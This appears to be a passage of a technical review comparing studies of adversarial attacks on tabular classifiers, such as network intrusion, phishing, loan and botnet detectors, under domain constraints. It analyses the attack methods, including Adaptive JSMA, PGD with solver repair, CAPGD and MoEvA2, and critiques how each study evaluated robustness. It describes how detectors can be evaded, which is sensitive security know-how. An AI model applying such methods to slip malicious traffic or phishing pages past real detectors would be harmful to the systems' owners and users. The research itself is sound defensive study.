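They ran the Adaptive JSMA on half of the test set and counted how often it raised or lowered each column, including changes made as repairs. The histogram of these counts barely changed when they reshuffled the training data or altered the training settings, which suggested that it captured something general about the task. A sketch consists of the *n* most frequent changes. They applied it to the other half of the test set.

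Sheatsley and colleagues describe no repair step for the sketches and rely on the histogram, which already counts the repairs. But changes that were valid in separate records may not be valid when combined in a new one, so the evidence that the examples made from sketches obey the constraints is weaker than for the Adaptive JSMA.

### Success rates in the two domains

The table gives averages over the five models for each dataset. "Same model" means a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's internals. "Other models" means transfer, the share of examples made against one model that also fooled the other four. All five models had the same design but different training data.

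| | NSL-KDD | UNSW-NB15 | MNIST | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered data | 77% | 75% | 98% | 82% |
| Adaptive JSMA, same model | 99.6% | 100% | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Adaptive JSMA, other models | 68% | 79% | 21% | 1.5% |
| Columns or pixel values in the sketch | 6 | 9 | 41 | 104 |
| Sketch, same model | 100% | 96% | 35% | 34% |
| Sketch, other models | 100% | 96% | 19% | 11% |

In the NSL-KDD run that Sheatsley and colleagues describe in most detail, the Adaptive JSMA changed 4.18 columns on average, or 3.4% of the total. Success rates were so close to 100% that the constraints can hardly have lowered them for these models and this budget, though they may have forced each attack to change more columns. Sheatsley and colleagues report no run against the same detectors without the constraints, so their results don't show how many of the roughly four changes were repairs made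 to satisfy them.

The detectors were also weak on unaltered data. In the same run, the test half contained 6,416 attack records, and the model labelled 2,532 of them (39%) benign before any were altered. The adversarial attack targeted the other 3,884. Because the detector already missed so many, its failure under adversarial attack is poor evidence about a detector that somebody would deploy. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, since the MNIST models classified 98% of unaltered digits correctly and the white-box attack fooled them just as often.

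Sheatsley and colleagues set the L0 budget for the sketches in both domains to the same share of features, roughly 4%, which gives 6 columns for NSL-KDD and 41 pixels for MNIST. Matching the number of changes instead would make the detectors look even worse, so this choice doesn't create the result. But the changes are hard to compare, because 41 altered pixels usually leave a digit readable, while six altered columns can give a flow a different protocol, service and history. L0 also doesn't limit how much each column changes.

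The two domains were about equally vulnerable to the white-box attack, and the detectors did far worse than the image classifiers against sketches and transfer. But sketches suit tables for a reason that has little to do with constraints. A sketch makes a fixed change to a few features, which is bound to work better where those features keep their meaning. The service column means the same thing in every record, whereas a given pixel may be part of the digit in one picture and background in the next. Universal perturbations designed for images normally change every pixel slightly, and this comparison didn't include one.

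Transfer rates varied more between types of model than the averages show. For each dataset, the researchers also trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On the network data, the sketches fooled the logistic regressions and support vector machines more than 80% of the time on average, but the decision trees only about a quarter of the time. The Adaptive JSMA's rates ranged from 8% to 81%. The researchers suggest that it transfers less well because it stops as soon as the record crosses one model's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may lie slightly further on.

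### Why the detectors were so fragile

Sheatsley and colleagues were surprised that changing only three columns was sometimes enough to fool a model on more than 80% of the test records. They attribute this to the small number of dimensions in network data and to some features being heavily skewed towards one class.

The skew is clear in NSL-KDD, where nearly all the adversarial examples switched the service to IRC and increased a count of operations on access-control files. The researchers found that records using IRC, and records with high counts, were overwhelmingly benign. The model had learned to treat either trait as a sign of harmless traffic, and the attack added those traits. This pattern probably reflects how the 1998 traffic was produced more than anything about networks in general. A detector trained on a network where attackers also use IRC would be unlikely to learn to associate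 IRC with harmless traffic.

The argument that low dimension contributes to vulnerability is weaker. Each feature has more influence on the decision when there are fewer of them, but the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues for L0 attacks suggests that having fewer features makes attacks harder, because an attacker must change a larger share of them. The experiments also can't separate the effect of low dimension from that of skewed features, because the network datasets had both and the image datasets had neither.

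If skew is the main cause, the study provides less evidence about constraints than it seems to. A model that classifies traffic as benign based on one column will be easy to fool whenever the constraints let the attacker set that column, as they did in this study.

### Five random features

Sheatsley and colleagues accept that an altered denial-of-service flow must still deny service. They didn't test whether altered flows did, because an attack's success depends on the network it targets, and the 1998 network would be hard to rebuild. Instead, they assumed that the attack depends on certain features, which the attacker therefore can't change, and measured whether changing the others was enough to produce adversarial examples.

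The researchers trained a new model on the full NSL-KDD training set and chose the test records that it classified most confidently, which they call the most representative. They used 100 records from each of three attack classes but only 17 from remote-to-local, because the model had classified no others in that class correctly. They then froze random sets of features, from 1 up to all 41, and ran the Adaptive JSMA on the rest. When a set size allowed more than 1,500 combinations, they sampled 1,500. They tried each of the resulting 55,723 sets on all 317 records, for a total of 17,664,191 attempts. They call all of these adversarial examples, but the total includes failed attempts.

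Success began to decline when the attacker controlled only about 12 of the 41 features (29%), and was still slightly under 50% with five. The decline started earlier than in the image experiments of Godfrey and colleagues, where success dropped markedly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions, though those experiments used a different attack and norm.

This is good evidence that the fragility was not limited to IRC and the file count. A random set of five features contains at least one of those two only 23% of the time, so the attack must also succeed with other features to reach a success rate near 50%. Choosing confidently classified records probably made the attack harder, if anything, but 317 records with so few from one class can't represent attack traffic as a whole.

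The random choice of features is a bigger weakness. In practice, the features an attacker can't change are likely to be the ones that make the traffic an attack, and a sensible model relies on those. As the fraud data of Zeng and colleagues showed, freezing the columns an attacker can't influence may remove nearly all the successful examples, and an average over random sets can miss such a case. A 50% success rate might mean that every set works on half of the records, or that half of the sets work on all of them. A defender would much prefer the second, because he could then try to build a detector on features that, if the attacker can't change them, leave only a set that doesn't work.

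Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that more restrictive constraints would have little impact on the attacker. This conclusion seems too strong, because limiting the attacker to five features halved their success.

### Records without traffic

All of these attacks altered feature vectors without generating any packets. Sheatsley and colleagues concede that building a flow by hand so that its extracted features match a given vector is "a non-trivial (and intractable) process". They suggest, without having tried it, that an attacker could use a traffic generator such as IXIA PerfectStorm, which produced the malicious flows in UNSW-NB15 and lets users specify the network, the attack and the service.

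The suggestion is plausible for columns that describe a single flow, such as its service or the number of bytes sent. Other NSL-KDD columns summarise the connections of the last two seconds, or a longer record of traffic to the same host. To change those, the attacker has to make more connections, each of which adds a record that the detector also classifies, and other people's traffic can affect the totals. The constraints in the study let the attack set these columns directly.

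The omission was not unusual, since Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) observe that most papers on attacks against network intrusion detectors don't discuss how realistic the attacks are. The 2020 examples are valid under a loose set of constraints, but nobody has shown that any of them is realisable.

### The narrower claim of 2022

The preprint concluded that constraints "do not appear to make a domain robust", while the journal version concludes only that *network* constraints do not appear to add robustness. The journal version's title also replaces "constrained domains" with network intrusion detection, and its statement that constraints caused no difficulty refers to the datasets instead of "the domains we studied". The preprint treated the high transfer rates as a sign that transfer is stronger in spaces with fewer dimensions, but the journal version attributes them to intrusion detectors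 specifically. The narrower claims fit the evidence better, since two datasets with one kind of rule can't support a conclusion about loans or power plants.

The experimental results stayed the same in the journal version. Its 3.99% success rate for user-to-root attacks is probably a misprint, apparently of "3: 99%", where 3 is the class number. The new material includes the discussion of traffic generators and a passage on rule-based detectors such as Snort, which have no gradients for the attack to follow. The authors think that an attacker could get around this by using knowledge of the rules to build records by hand, or by querying the system repeatedly.

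In both versions, Sheatsley and colleagues allow that constraints may protect models in other domains. They mention malware, where an attacker has to change a program's code without breaking what it does. By the time the journal version appeared, members of the same group (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) had already found that constraints made valid adversarial examples far harder to produce in network data.

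## The 2021 experiments that enforced learned constraints

The opposite claim, that constraints protect a model, comes mainly from a paper that Sheatsley and colleagues published at a computer security conference in November 2021. Three of the six authors had also worked on the 2020 preprint. The team learned the constraints from data, ran attacks that ignored them, and used a solver to repair the examples that violated them. Enforcing the constraints raised the models' accuracy under attack, and the team concluded that constrained domains are "naturally more robust" than images. They criticised the 2020 method for relying on expert knowledge of the rules but did not explain why the two studies reached opposite conclusions.

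### Learning rules from valid records

The learning method comes from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. It starts with every rule that could possibly hold, goes through the data, and deletes each rule that any record breaks. It needs no examples of invalid records, which is convenient because datasets rarely contain any. Sheatsley and colleagues illustrate it with two yes-or-no columns, *a* and *b*, for which there are four candidate rules:

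- *a* is yes or *b* is yes
- *a* is yes or *b* is no
- *a* is no or *b* is yes
- *a* is no or *b* is no

Suppose the data consist of two records, (no, no) and (yes, yes). The record (no, no) breaks the first rule in the list, and (yes, yes) breaks the last. The two remaining rules hold together only when the columns are equal, so the algorithm has found that relation from the data alone.

For columns with more than two values, each rule contains a list of values for every column, and a record satisfies the rule if it matches the list in at least one column:

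x₁ ∈ S₁ or x₂ ∈ S₂ or … or xₙ ∈ Sₙ

A clustering algorithm first groups the values in each numerical column into ranges, which the learner then treats as categories. The resulting rules can express that large loans never come with tiny instalments, but they can't express the instalment formula, because the learner can't distinguish between amounts in the same range.

A single malformed record can also make Valiant's algorithm delete a true rule. The algorithm learns "hard" constraints, which every record must satisfy, as Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) point out in *CaFA*, a system for attacking models of tabular data. They prefer methods that tolerate a small rate of violations.

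The number of candidate rules multiplies with each added feature, which is presumably why Sheatsley and colleagues cut NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11. That left about 10,000 candidates, which took three minutes to check against some 150,000 records. Clustering was much slower and brought the total time to just over three days. With all 41 features, even two values per feature would give 2.2 trillion candidates, which would take more than a thousand years to check at the speed they measured.

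### Memorising and generalising

The number of values each list may contain determines how strict the learned rules are. Sheatsley and colleagues show this with two columns, one that takes the values A to D and another that takes 1 to 4. The data contain only four of the 16 possible records: A4, B4, C4 and D1.

| Values in each list | Records allowed | Allowed but never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | D2, D3, D4 |
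| 2 | 5 | D4 |
| 3 | 4 | none |

With one value per list, only one rule remains: the letter is D or the number is 4. With longer lists, each rule forbids fewer records, but many more rules remain and together they forbid more. At three values, the algorithm has memorised the dataset. The rules allow only the records in it, so an attacker who obeys them can only submit exact copies.

Sheatsley and colleagues used one value per list in their experiments. They prove that this setting allows the most records, so they call it the worst case for the defender. If even the loosest constraints protect a model, stricter ones should protect it at least as well.

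This reasoning covers only the sets of rules that the method can learn from a given dataset. At every setting, the learned rules may forbid a combination that real networks permit but the dataset lacks. The domain's true rules could therefore leave an attacker more freedom than the "worst case" does.

The proof also assumes that every column has at least three values. When a column has only two, a list of one value is also a list of all values but one, so the loosest and strictest settings are the same. This is why the learned rules in the example with *a* and *b* allow exactly the two records in the data. On NSL-KDD, the clustering found 18 ranges, an average of two for each of the nine numerical columns. The rules in the experiments were therefore probably closer to a list of the combinations of ranges that had occurred than "most general" suggests, although an attacker could still move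 freely within a range.

For columns with more values, the same setting can miss obvious rules. In another of the paper's examples, SSH (remote login) runs only over TCP, NTP (clock synchronisation) only over UDP, and DNS (which looks up internet names) over either. One-value lists give six candidate rules for this table. Between them, the four valid combinations of protocol and service break all six, so no rules remain. The paper reaches the correct constraint only by using lists of two services.

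### The attacks and the repair

The algorithm learned 5,330 rules from the full NSL-KDD dataset and 1,995 from the full set of about 10,000 web pages, some of them phishing pages. Ten features described each page, including the length of its address and the share of its links that lead to other sites. The models were small fully connected neural networks.

The attacks were white-box, and any wrong label counted as a success. At each step, an attack could move a numerical column by 0.01 of its range or switch a category, so 35 steps could shift a numerical column by at most 0.35 of its range. The attacker also had to keep each column within the range seen for the record's class, during both the attack and the repair.

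PGD changes every column at every step. Sheatsley and colleagues suspected that this makes its results hard to repair, so they designed an alternative, the Constrained Saliency Projection (CSP). Like the 2020 attack, CSP considers only columns that have opposite effects on the desired class and the other classes. It scores each column by the product of the two effects, moves the one with the largest score by one small step, and recalculates. For attacks without a target class, it moves the input away from the correct class instead. This search ignores the constraints, and the repair comes afterwards.

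The repair used the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland algorithm (DPLL), a standard method for deciding whether a set of logical rules has a solution. For each attacked record, it worked as follows:

1. Check the record against the learned rules. If it satisfies them all, leave it alone.
2. Otherwise, count for each column how many rules its current value satisfies.
3. Free the columns that satisfy the fewest rules, up to 20% of all columns, and fix the others.
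4. Try values for the free columns one after another, backing up whenever a rule can no longer hold, until the record satisfies every rule or no options remain.

With 10 or 11 columns, the 20% limit let the solver change at most two columns per record. The solver also used no information about the model, so nothing in the procedure kept a repair from producing a valid record that the model classified correctly again.

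### How often the attacks produced valid examples

After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the PGD examples were invalid on both datasets, and as many as 82% were. At ten steps, at most 10% of the CSP examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for PGD. The solver repaired nearly all the invalid CSP examples but failed on about 40% of the PGD examples for the phishing data.

This is good evidence that PGD, used as it is on images, mostly produces records that break the learned rules. The comparison with CSP is less informative because the two attacks had changed the records by very different amounts after the same number of steps. In ten steps, CSP can move the numerical columns by 0.10 in total, while PGD can move each of them by 0.10. An attack that barely changes a record will rarely break a rule, so a low rate of invalid examples means little unless the attack also fools the model.

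Enforcing the constraints restored up to 34% of accuracy (presumably percentage points), with the largest gain for PGD on the phishing data. Sheatsley and colleagues describe two reasons for such gains. When PGD took only a few steps, the solver could repair most of its examples, but the model then classified many of them correctly. When PGD took many steps on NSL-KDD, accuracy rose because there were more examples that the solver could not repair.

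Sheatsley and colleagues also plotted accuracy under CSP, but they based their argument that constraints add robustness on PGD. If at most 10% of the CSP examples were invalid after ten steps, enforcing the constraints changed or discarded at most 10% of them, so it can't have raised accuracy by more than 10 points, compared with 34 for PGD. CSP would have been the natural attack on which to base a claim about robustness, since they themselves recommend it for constrained domains.

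### Archipelagos

In preliminary experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues enforced the constraints at every step of the attack instead of repairing the result. In some cases, this kept the attack from moving far from the original input. They compare the valid records to "archipelagos" in which each input is confined to a small island, and the inputs of an unconstrained domain to a supercontinent. They infer that tests with ordinary attacks overestimate the real threat, sometimes by a lot.

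The loan record shows how such islands arise. Changing only the amount or only the instalment makes the record invalid, so an attack that changes one column at a time and requires a valid record after every change can't make its first change. But changing both values can produce a valid record, which the attacker can submit without submitting the invalid records in between.

The islands therefore obstruct a particular way of searching. They don't show that valid adversarial examples are rare, since the neighbouring islands may contain plenty. The learning method may also have created some of the islands, because its clustering can leave gaps between the ranges of a numerical column wherever the dataset has no values. Sheatsley and colleagues give no figures for these experiments.

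### Whether the constraints caused the gain

The scoring rule could account for much of the restored accuracy, because it counted examples that the solver couldn't repair as correctly classified. The solver couldn't repair about 40% of the PGD examples for the phishing data, so accuracy could not fall below roughly 40%, even if the model mislabelled every other example. That floor is higher than the 34-point gain, although the two figures may come from different numbers of steps. The scoring rule can't explain all of the restored accuracy, because the model also classified many repaired examples correctly.

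"Beyond repair" meant only that the solver found no valid record after changing up to two columns, which it chose without using the model. A better attack might have found a valid adversarial example close to the same input. PGD raised the model's error without enforcing the constraints, and the solver then tried to restore validity without taking the error into account. The accuracy that remained is therefore an upper bound on the models' robustness, which may have been much lower.

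There is also some doubt about the rules themselves, because some genuine records break them. To see whether the rules generalise, Sheatsley and colleagues learned a separate set from the training data alone and checked it against the test records. On NSL-KDD, 401 genuine test records (1.7%) broke at least one of the 5,874 rules, and on the phishing data 14 records (0.45%) broke at least one of 2,143. Sheatsley and colleagues conclude that the rules generalise well, because these rates are far lower than those for adversarial examples.

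The attacks used rules learned from the full datasets, so no genuine record in those datasets breaks them. Adding the test records apparently removed 544 rules for NSL-KDD, or 9% of the total, and 148 for the phishing data, or 7%, because each of those rules forbade something that occurs in genuine records. More data would probably remove more rules.

A low violation rate among genuine records is also a weak test for this purpose. Most test records resemble common training records, so they would satisfy the rules even if the rules were badly wrong about rare combinations. Adversarial examples are much more likely to contain rare combinations, and the dataset provides little evidence about which of those are possible.

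Sheatsley and colleagues checked some of the rules by hand. They confirmed, for instance, that a connection the other machine rejects carries no data, which follows from how the dataset measures traffic. Another rule described how failed connections to a service spread across different machines, a pattern that occurred almost exclusively in probing attacks in the data. They count this rule as a success because it agrees with how probing works, but it describes the habits of the attackers in the dataset, and no protocol would stop another attacker from behaving differently. Learned rules that include such habits make the domain seem more constrained than it is.

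Finally, the study compares the same models with and without enforcement and includes no experiments on images, so it can't establish that a phishing detector is more robust than an image classifier.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used NSL-KDD, but they had little else in common.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Features of NSL-KDD | All 41 | 11, without protocol or service |
| Domain constraints | Which columns each protocol allows | Which combinations of values occur across all 11 columns |
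| Attacker constraints | None in the main experiment | Values within the range seen for the class |
| Enforcement | Repair after each change, then continue the attack | One repair at the end, of at most two columns |
| Attack behind the main result | Changes a few influential columns | PGD, which changes every column slightly |
| Goal | Make malicious traffic look benign | Any wrong label |
| Score | Share of attempts labelled benign | Accuracy, with unrepaired examples counted as correct |
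| Comparison | Network models with image models | The same model with and without enforcement |

The difference in goals can't explain the disagreement. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task than one who needs the label "benign", so this difference alone should have made the 2021 models look more vulnerable.

The choice of features probably affected the results a good deal. Nearly all the 2020 adversarial examples for NSL-KDD changed the service and the file-access count, but neither was among the 11 features that remained in 2021. The attacker's two most useful features were therefore missing from the start, for a reason unrelated to constraints. Other features could still be used, though, since the 2020 attack succeeded almost half the time with five random features.

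Without the protocol column, the 2021 study also couldn't test the rule that a UDP flow has no TCP flags, which Sheatsley and colleagues use to introduce the subject. The new constraints were stricter in another way, because they limited combinations of values across all columns at once. The attacker also had no general way to resolve conflicts comparable to switching the protocol in 2020, and the limits on each class's values narrowed the options further.

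The 2020 and 2021 experiments differed just as much in their attacks and in the timing of the repair. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues made repairs during the attack, so a repair that happened to help the model only set the attack back. In 2021, the repair came last, so the attempt failed if the repair restored the correct label.

The studies' results on validity agree where their methods are most similar. CSP, like the 2020 attack, changes one influential column at a time, and the solver could repair nearly all of CSP's invalid examples. The 2020 attack also satisfied its constraints easily. The claim that constraints protect the model is based on results from PGD, which the 2020 study didn't use.

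The scoring widened the gap because the 2021 experiments counted unrepairable examples in the model's favour. In 2020, the repairs inside the attack were meant to keep every example valid, so scoring unrepairable examples was rarely an issue.

The conclusions also answer different questions, so both can be true. In 2020, Sheatsley and colleagues asked whether constrained models are as easy to fool as image models, and found that models trained on the two intrusion datasets were. In 2021, they asked whether enforcing constraints makes a given attack less successful, and found that it does for PGD.

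Neither paper reports an experiment that would separate these explanations, such as running the 2020 attack on the 11 features with the learned rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues came closer by keeping Valiant's constraints but replacing the attack with a version of PGD designed for tabular data. It produced valid examples that fooled the model in 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. They present this as evidence against the 2021 claim, and it does suggest that much of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the attack. It is weaker evidence about real traffic or web pages, because they also found that examples that satisfy Valiant's rules are often impossible to build.

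## Stronger attacks on tabular data and how they changed the picture

In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues repaired altered records only after the attack had finished, and the repair could restore the correct label. Simonetto and colleagues had the same problem that year with loan records and botnet traffic. They ran PGD, then used an optimisation solver to find a valid record close to the result. The solver always succeeded on the botnet data, but the neural network classified every repaired flow correctly. On the loan data, the solver found a valid record within the perturbation budget for only 2.43% of applications, and the model misclassified none of them. They concluded that an attack has to optimise for misclassification and validity together.

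### Penalties for broken rules

An attack that follows gradients needs to know how badly a record breaks a rule, and a yes-or-no check doesn't provide that. Simonetto and colleagues therefore turn each rule in their constraint language into a number. The language consists of rules (ω) built from numerical expressions (ψ):

ω := ω₁ ∧ ω₂ | ω₁ ∨ ω₂ | ψ₁ ⋈ ψ₂ | f ∈ {ψ₁, …, ψₖ}

ψ := c | f | ψ₁ ⊕ ψ₂ | xᵢ

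Vertical bars separate the options, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and ⋈ stands for any of the comparisons <, ≤, =, ≠, ≥ and >. In an expression, c is a constant, f is a column, xᵢ is a column's value before the attack, and ⊕ is an arithmetic operation. Each rule has a penalty that is zero if the record obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| ψ₁ ≤ ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂) |
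| ψ₁ < ψ₂ | max(0, ψ₁ − ψ₂ + τ), where τ is a tiny constant |
| ψ₁ = ψ₂ | the absolute difference between ψ₁ and ψ₂ |
| ψ is in a list | the distance from ψ to the nearest value in the list |
| ω₁ and ω₂ | the sum of the two penalties |
| ω₁ or ω₂ | the smaller of the two penalties |

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan rule that an applicant can't have more open credit accounts than accounts in total. For an applicant with 9 open accounts out of 12, the penalty for breaking this rule is max(0, 9 − 12) = 0. If an attack raises the open accounts to 14 without changing the total, the penalty becomes 14 − 12 = 2. Lowering the open accounts by one or raising the total by one would each reduce the penalty by 1, so the attack can use the penalty's gradient to determine which columns to change and in which direction.

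The penalty for breaking the instalment formula is calculated the same way. If the loan rises from $10,000 to $10,500 but the instalment stays at $332.14, the instalment is $16.61 too low, and the penalty in raw units is 16.61. A record that breaks both rules has a total penalty of 18.61, which adds 16.61 dollars to 2 accounts. The scale of the columns therefore influences which broken rule the attack puts the most weight on fixing.

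Constrained Projected Gradient Descent (CPGD), the attack that Simonetto and colleagues built on these penalties, replaces the loss that PGD tries to raise with

L(x) = ℓ(h(x), y) − Σ penalty(x, ωᵢ)

where h(x) is the model's output, y is the correct label and ℓ is the model's ordinary loss. A change that misleads the model now gains the attack less if it breaks a rule. CPGD uses gradients only for convex penalties, which have no false minima to trap it, and a separate repair step deals with the other rules.

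Maximizing this sum doesn't guarantee a valid record, because a large gain in the model's error can outweigh the penalty for a broken rule. CPGD found a valid record for 61.68% of 4,000 loan applications and fooled the network on 22.03%, but it did both at once for only 9.85%. Doubling the iterations from 1,000 to 2,000 added less than a percentage point. On the botnet data, it fooled the network on 17.57% of flows but never produced a valid record. Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to the number of rules. The botnet data have 360, each of which adds a term to the penalty, and the gradients of these terms can point in opposite directions.

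### An evolutionary search

Their other attack, MoEvA2, uses no gradients. It is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate records over many generations:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record.
2. Create new candidates by exchanging stretches of columns between two existing ones, then alter some columns at random within the limits that apply to single columns.
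3. Give each candidate three scores, all of which should be low: the model's probability for the original class, the distance from the original record and the total penalty.
4. Keep the candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every score, fill the remaining places so that the population stays varied, and return to step 2.

Starting from the original record worked better in preliminary tests than starting from random ones, because the original already satisfies the rules and random records usually don't. The search also never adds the three scores together, so the population can hold both a record that fools the model but breaks a rule and a valid record that doesn't fool it yet. A later generation may combine their columns. The search can therefore pass through invalid records on the way to a valid one, which avoids the "archipelagos" that trapped attacks requiring validity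 at every step.

MoEvA2 succeeded on 97.48% of the loan applications and on all 389 botnet flows. Plain PGD had produced no valid adversarial example against the same botnet detector. MoEvA2 needed 1,000 generations to succeed on all the botnet flows. After 100, it had fooled the detector on only 12.92% of them, so a researcher who stopped there would have estimated the detector's robust accuracy at about 87%.

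The search needs the model's probabilities but not its internals, so it also works on random forests, which combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients. It succeeded on 41.51% of loan applications against a forest, but on only 5.41% of botnet flows, even with 1,000 generations.

### A better gradient attack

In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues re-examined CPGD to find out why it had performed so badly. One possible reason was its step size, which shrinks on a fixed schedule whether or not the attack is making progress. For the ten iterations they allowed, the published formula sets the first step at a tenth of the perturbation budget and makes each later step a tenth of the one before. If the attack scales each gradient to length one, as L2 attacks usually do, all ten steps together cover at most about 11% of the allowed distance. Part of CPGD's poor performance in that study may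 therefore have had nothing to do with constraints.

The new attack, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), keeps the loss with penalties but starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It also uses momentum, combining 75% of the new gradient step with 25% of the previous move. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget, in case starting from the original leads it into a region where every record is invalid.

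After every move, a repair step recalculates any column that a rule sets equal to a formula. In the loan example, it updates the instalment whenever the attack changes the amount. For other kinds of rules, the attack relies on the penalties alone.

Simonetto and colleagues then removed these parts one at a time. The adaptive step often mattered most. Without it, one model's accuracy under attack on intensive-care records was 42.3% instead of 10.2%. Removing the repair after each move made a clear difference only on the loan data, where one model's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 30.4%. This fits the rules involved, because the loan data must satisfy equations such as the instalment formula, while the phishing data have inequalities and if-then rules.

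### CAA and its results

Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD on every record, then runs the slower MoEvA2 on those where CAPGD failed. It counts a success only if the altered record satisfies the constraints, stays within the budget and is misclassified. The 2023 version also included CPGD, which the 2024 version left out. Across all the tests, CPGD succeeded on 132 records, and CAPGD succeeded on all of them and thousands more. CAPGD and MoEvA2 complement each other better, with 477 records vulnerable only to CAPGD and 953 vulnerable only to MoEvA2.

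The study used four datasets and attacked only the class that matters most in each.

| Data | Records | Columns | Relations between columns | Records attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | Phishing addresses |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 (47 in one-hot form) | 10 | Unpaid loans |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 30 | Patients who died |
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | Botnet flows |

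On each dataset, Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network designed for tables. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs columns by their relevance. RLN tunes how strongly training restrains individual weights, STG learns gates that switch columns off, and VIME first learns to fill in missing values. The attack budget was an L2 distance of 0.5 for all five. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for some of the twenty combinations.

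| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Phishing, STG | 93.3 | 93.3 | 72.6 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Loans, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| Loans, STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
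| Intensive care, STG | 77.6 | 77.5 | 65.1 | 68.8 | 63.8 |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet, RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

CPGD lowered the accuracy of the phishing detector built on TabTransformer by less than two points, while CAPGD lowered it by more than 82 points under the same rules and budget. CPGD never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 5 points, so testing with CPGD alone would have made all twenty models look robust.

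The stronger attacks did not defeat every model, though. CAA left nine of the twenty combinations below 12% but ten above 45%. On the loan data, CAPGD reduced STG only from 66.4% to 55.5%, and CAA reduced it to 53.6%. BF*, an older search attack, reduced it slightly further, to 53.0%, which was the only case where any attack beat CAA.

CAPGD took between 1 and 9 seconds per model, and MoEvA2 took between 48 and 165. On the loan data with RLN, CAA took 10 seconds, compared with 50 for MoEvA2, because CAPGD had already succeeded on most of the records. On intensive-care records with TabNet, BF* ran for nearly three hours and left accuracy at 73.1%, while CAA reduced it to 5.3% in 25 seconds.

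### The botnet data and the meaning of a failed attack

On the botnet data, CAPGD did not lower the accuracy of any of the five models, so a test with gradient attacks alone would have put their robust accuracy between 95% and 98%. With 100 iterations of MoEvA2, robust accuracy fell to 0% for TabNet and 40.8% for VIME, but barely changed for the other three. Because its gradient stage found no adversarial examples, CAA got the same results as MoEvA2 and took 9 to 25 seconds longer. Simonetto and colleagues then varied the length of the search inside CAA.

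| Botnet detector | 50 iterations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 76.0% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| RLN | 95.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

RLN's 94% in the main results therefore came from stopping the search too early, a danger the 2021 experiments on the same traffic had already shown. The longer search was also feasible. If the time grows in proportion to the number of iterations, 1,000 iterations take between 15 and 30 minutes per model on the hardware used.

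A larger perturbation budget did not expose the same weakness. With 100 iterations, RLN stayed at 94.0% even when the budget rose from 0.5 to 5. Valid adversarial examples existed within 0.5 for practically every flow, but the attack needed more than 100 iterations to find them. STG also stayed at 95.3% at every budget. Given what happened with RLN, that is weak evidence of STG's robustness, and its result after 1,000 iterations is a better measure.

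It is unclear from the published scores why TabTransformer and STG resisted the attacks. STG's gates discard columns, and 324 of the 756 botnet columns are immutable, so the detector may rely mainly on columns that the attacker can't change. That would be real protection, but it would come from the limits on the attacker and the choice of features. Alternatively, the model's probabilities may barely respond to small changes in the input, which would leave the attack's search without guidance.

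The scores on the loan data are enough to show that an attack can miss many adversarial examples. Any change allowed under a budget of 1 is also allowed under a budget of 5, so true robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows. But STG's measured accuracy under CAA rose from 38.5% at a budget of 1 to 48.9% at a budget of 5. At the larger budget, CAA must have missed valid adversarial examples for at least a tenth of the records, probably because it had a larger space to search in the same time.

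A failed attack is thus weak evidence of robustness unless the researchers also show that the attack was strong enough. They can lengthen the search until the success rate levels off, and add a different type of attack, since gradient attacks and evolutionary search fail on different records. If robust accuracy rises with the budget, that suggests a problem with the attack.

### Attacks since 2025

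The CAA scores are now mainly of historical interest, since the architectures date from 2018 to 2021, but later work still builds on the attacks. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) used CAPGD and CAA against newer models pretrained on many tables. It did not use CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues that had overturned the earlier result with learned rules, because the program that mines CaFA's rules couldn't handle the number of constraints involved.

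CaFA has the same three stages as the 2021 method of Sheatsley and colleagues. Its version of PGD, however, scales each step to the range of the column, rounds whole-number columns, and switches a category only to the option best supported by the gradients from all steps so far. An optional extension reruns the attack repeatedly, each time freezing the column that contributes least, so that fewer columns change. In the final repair, the solver frees as few columns as it can, up to half of them, whereas the 2021 solver could free only a fifth. That looser limit may explain some of CaFA's higher success rate, but the result still suggests that a repair at the end can work if the attack has followed the column types from the start and changed little.

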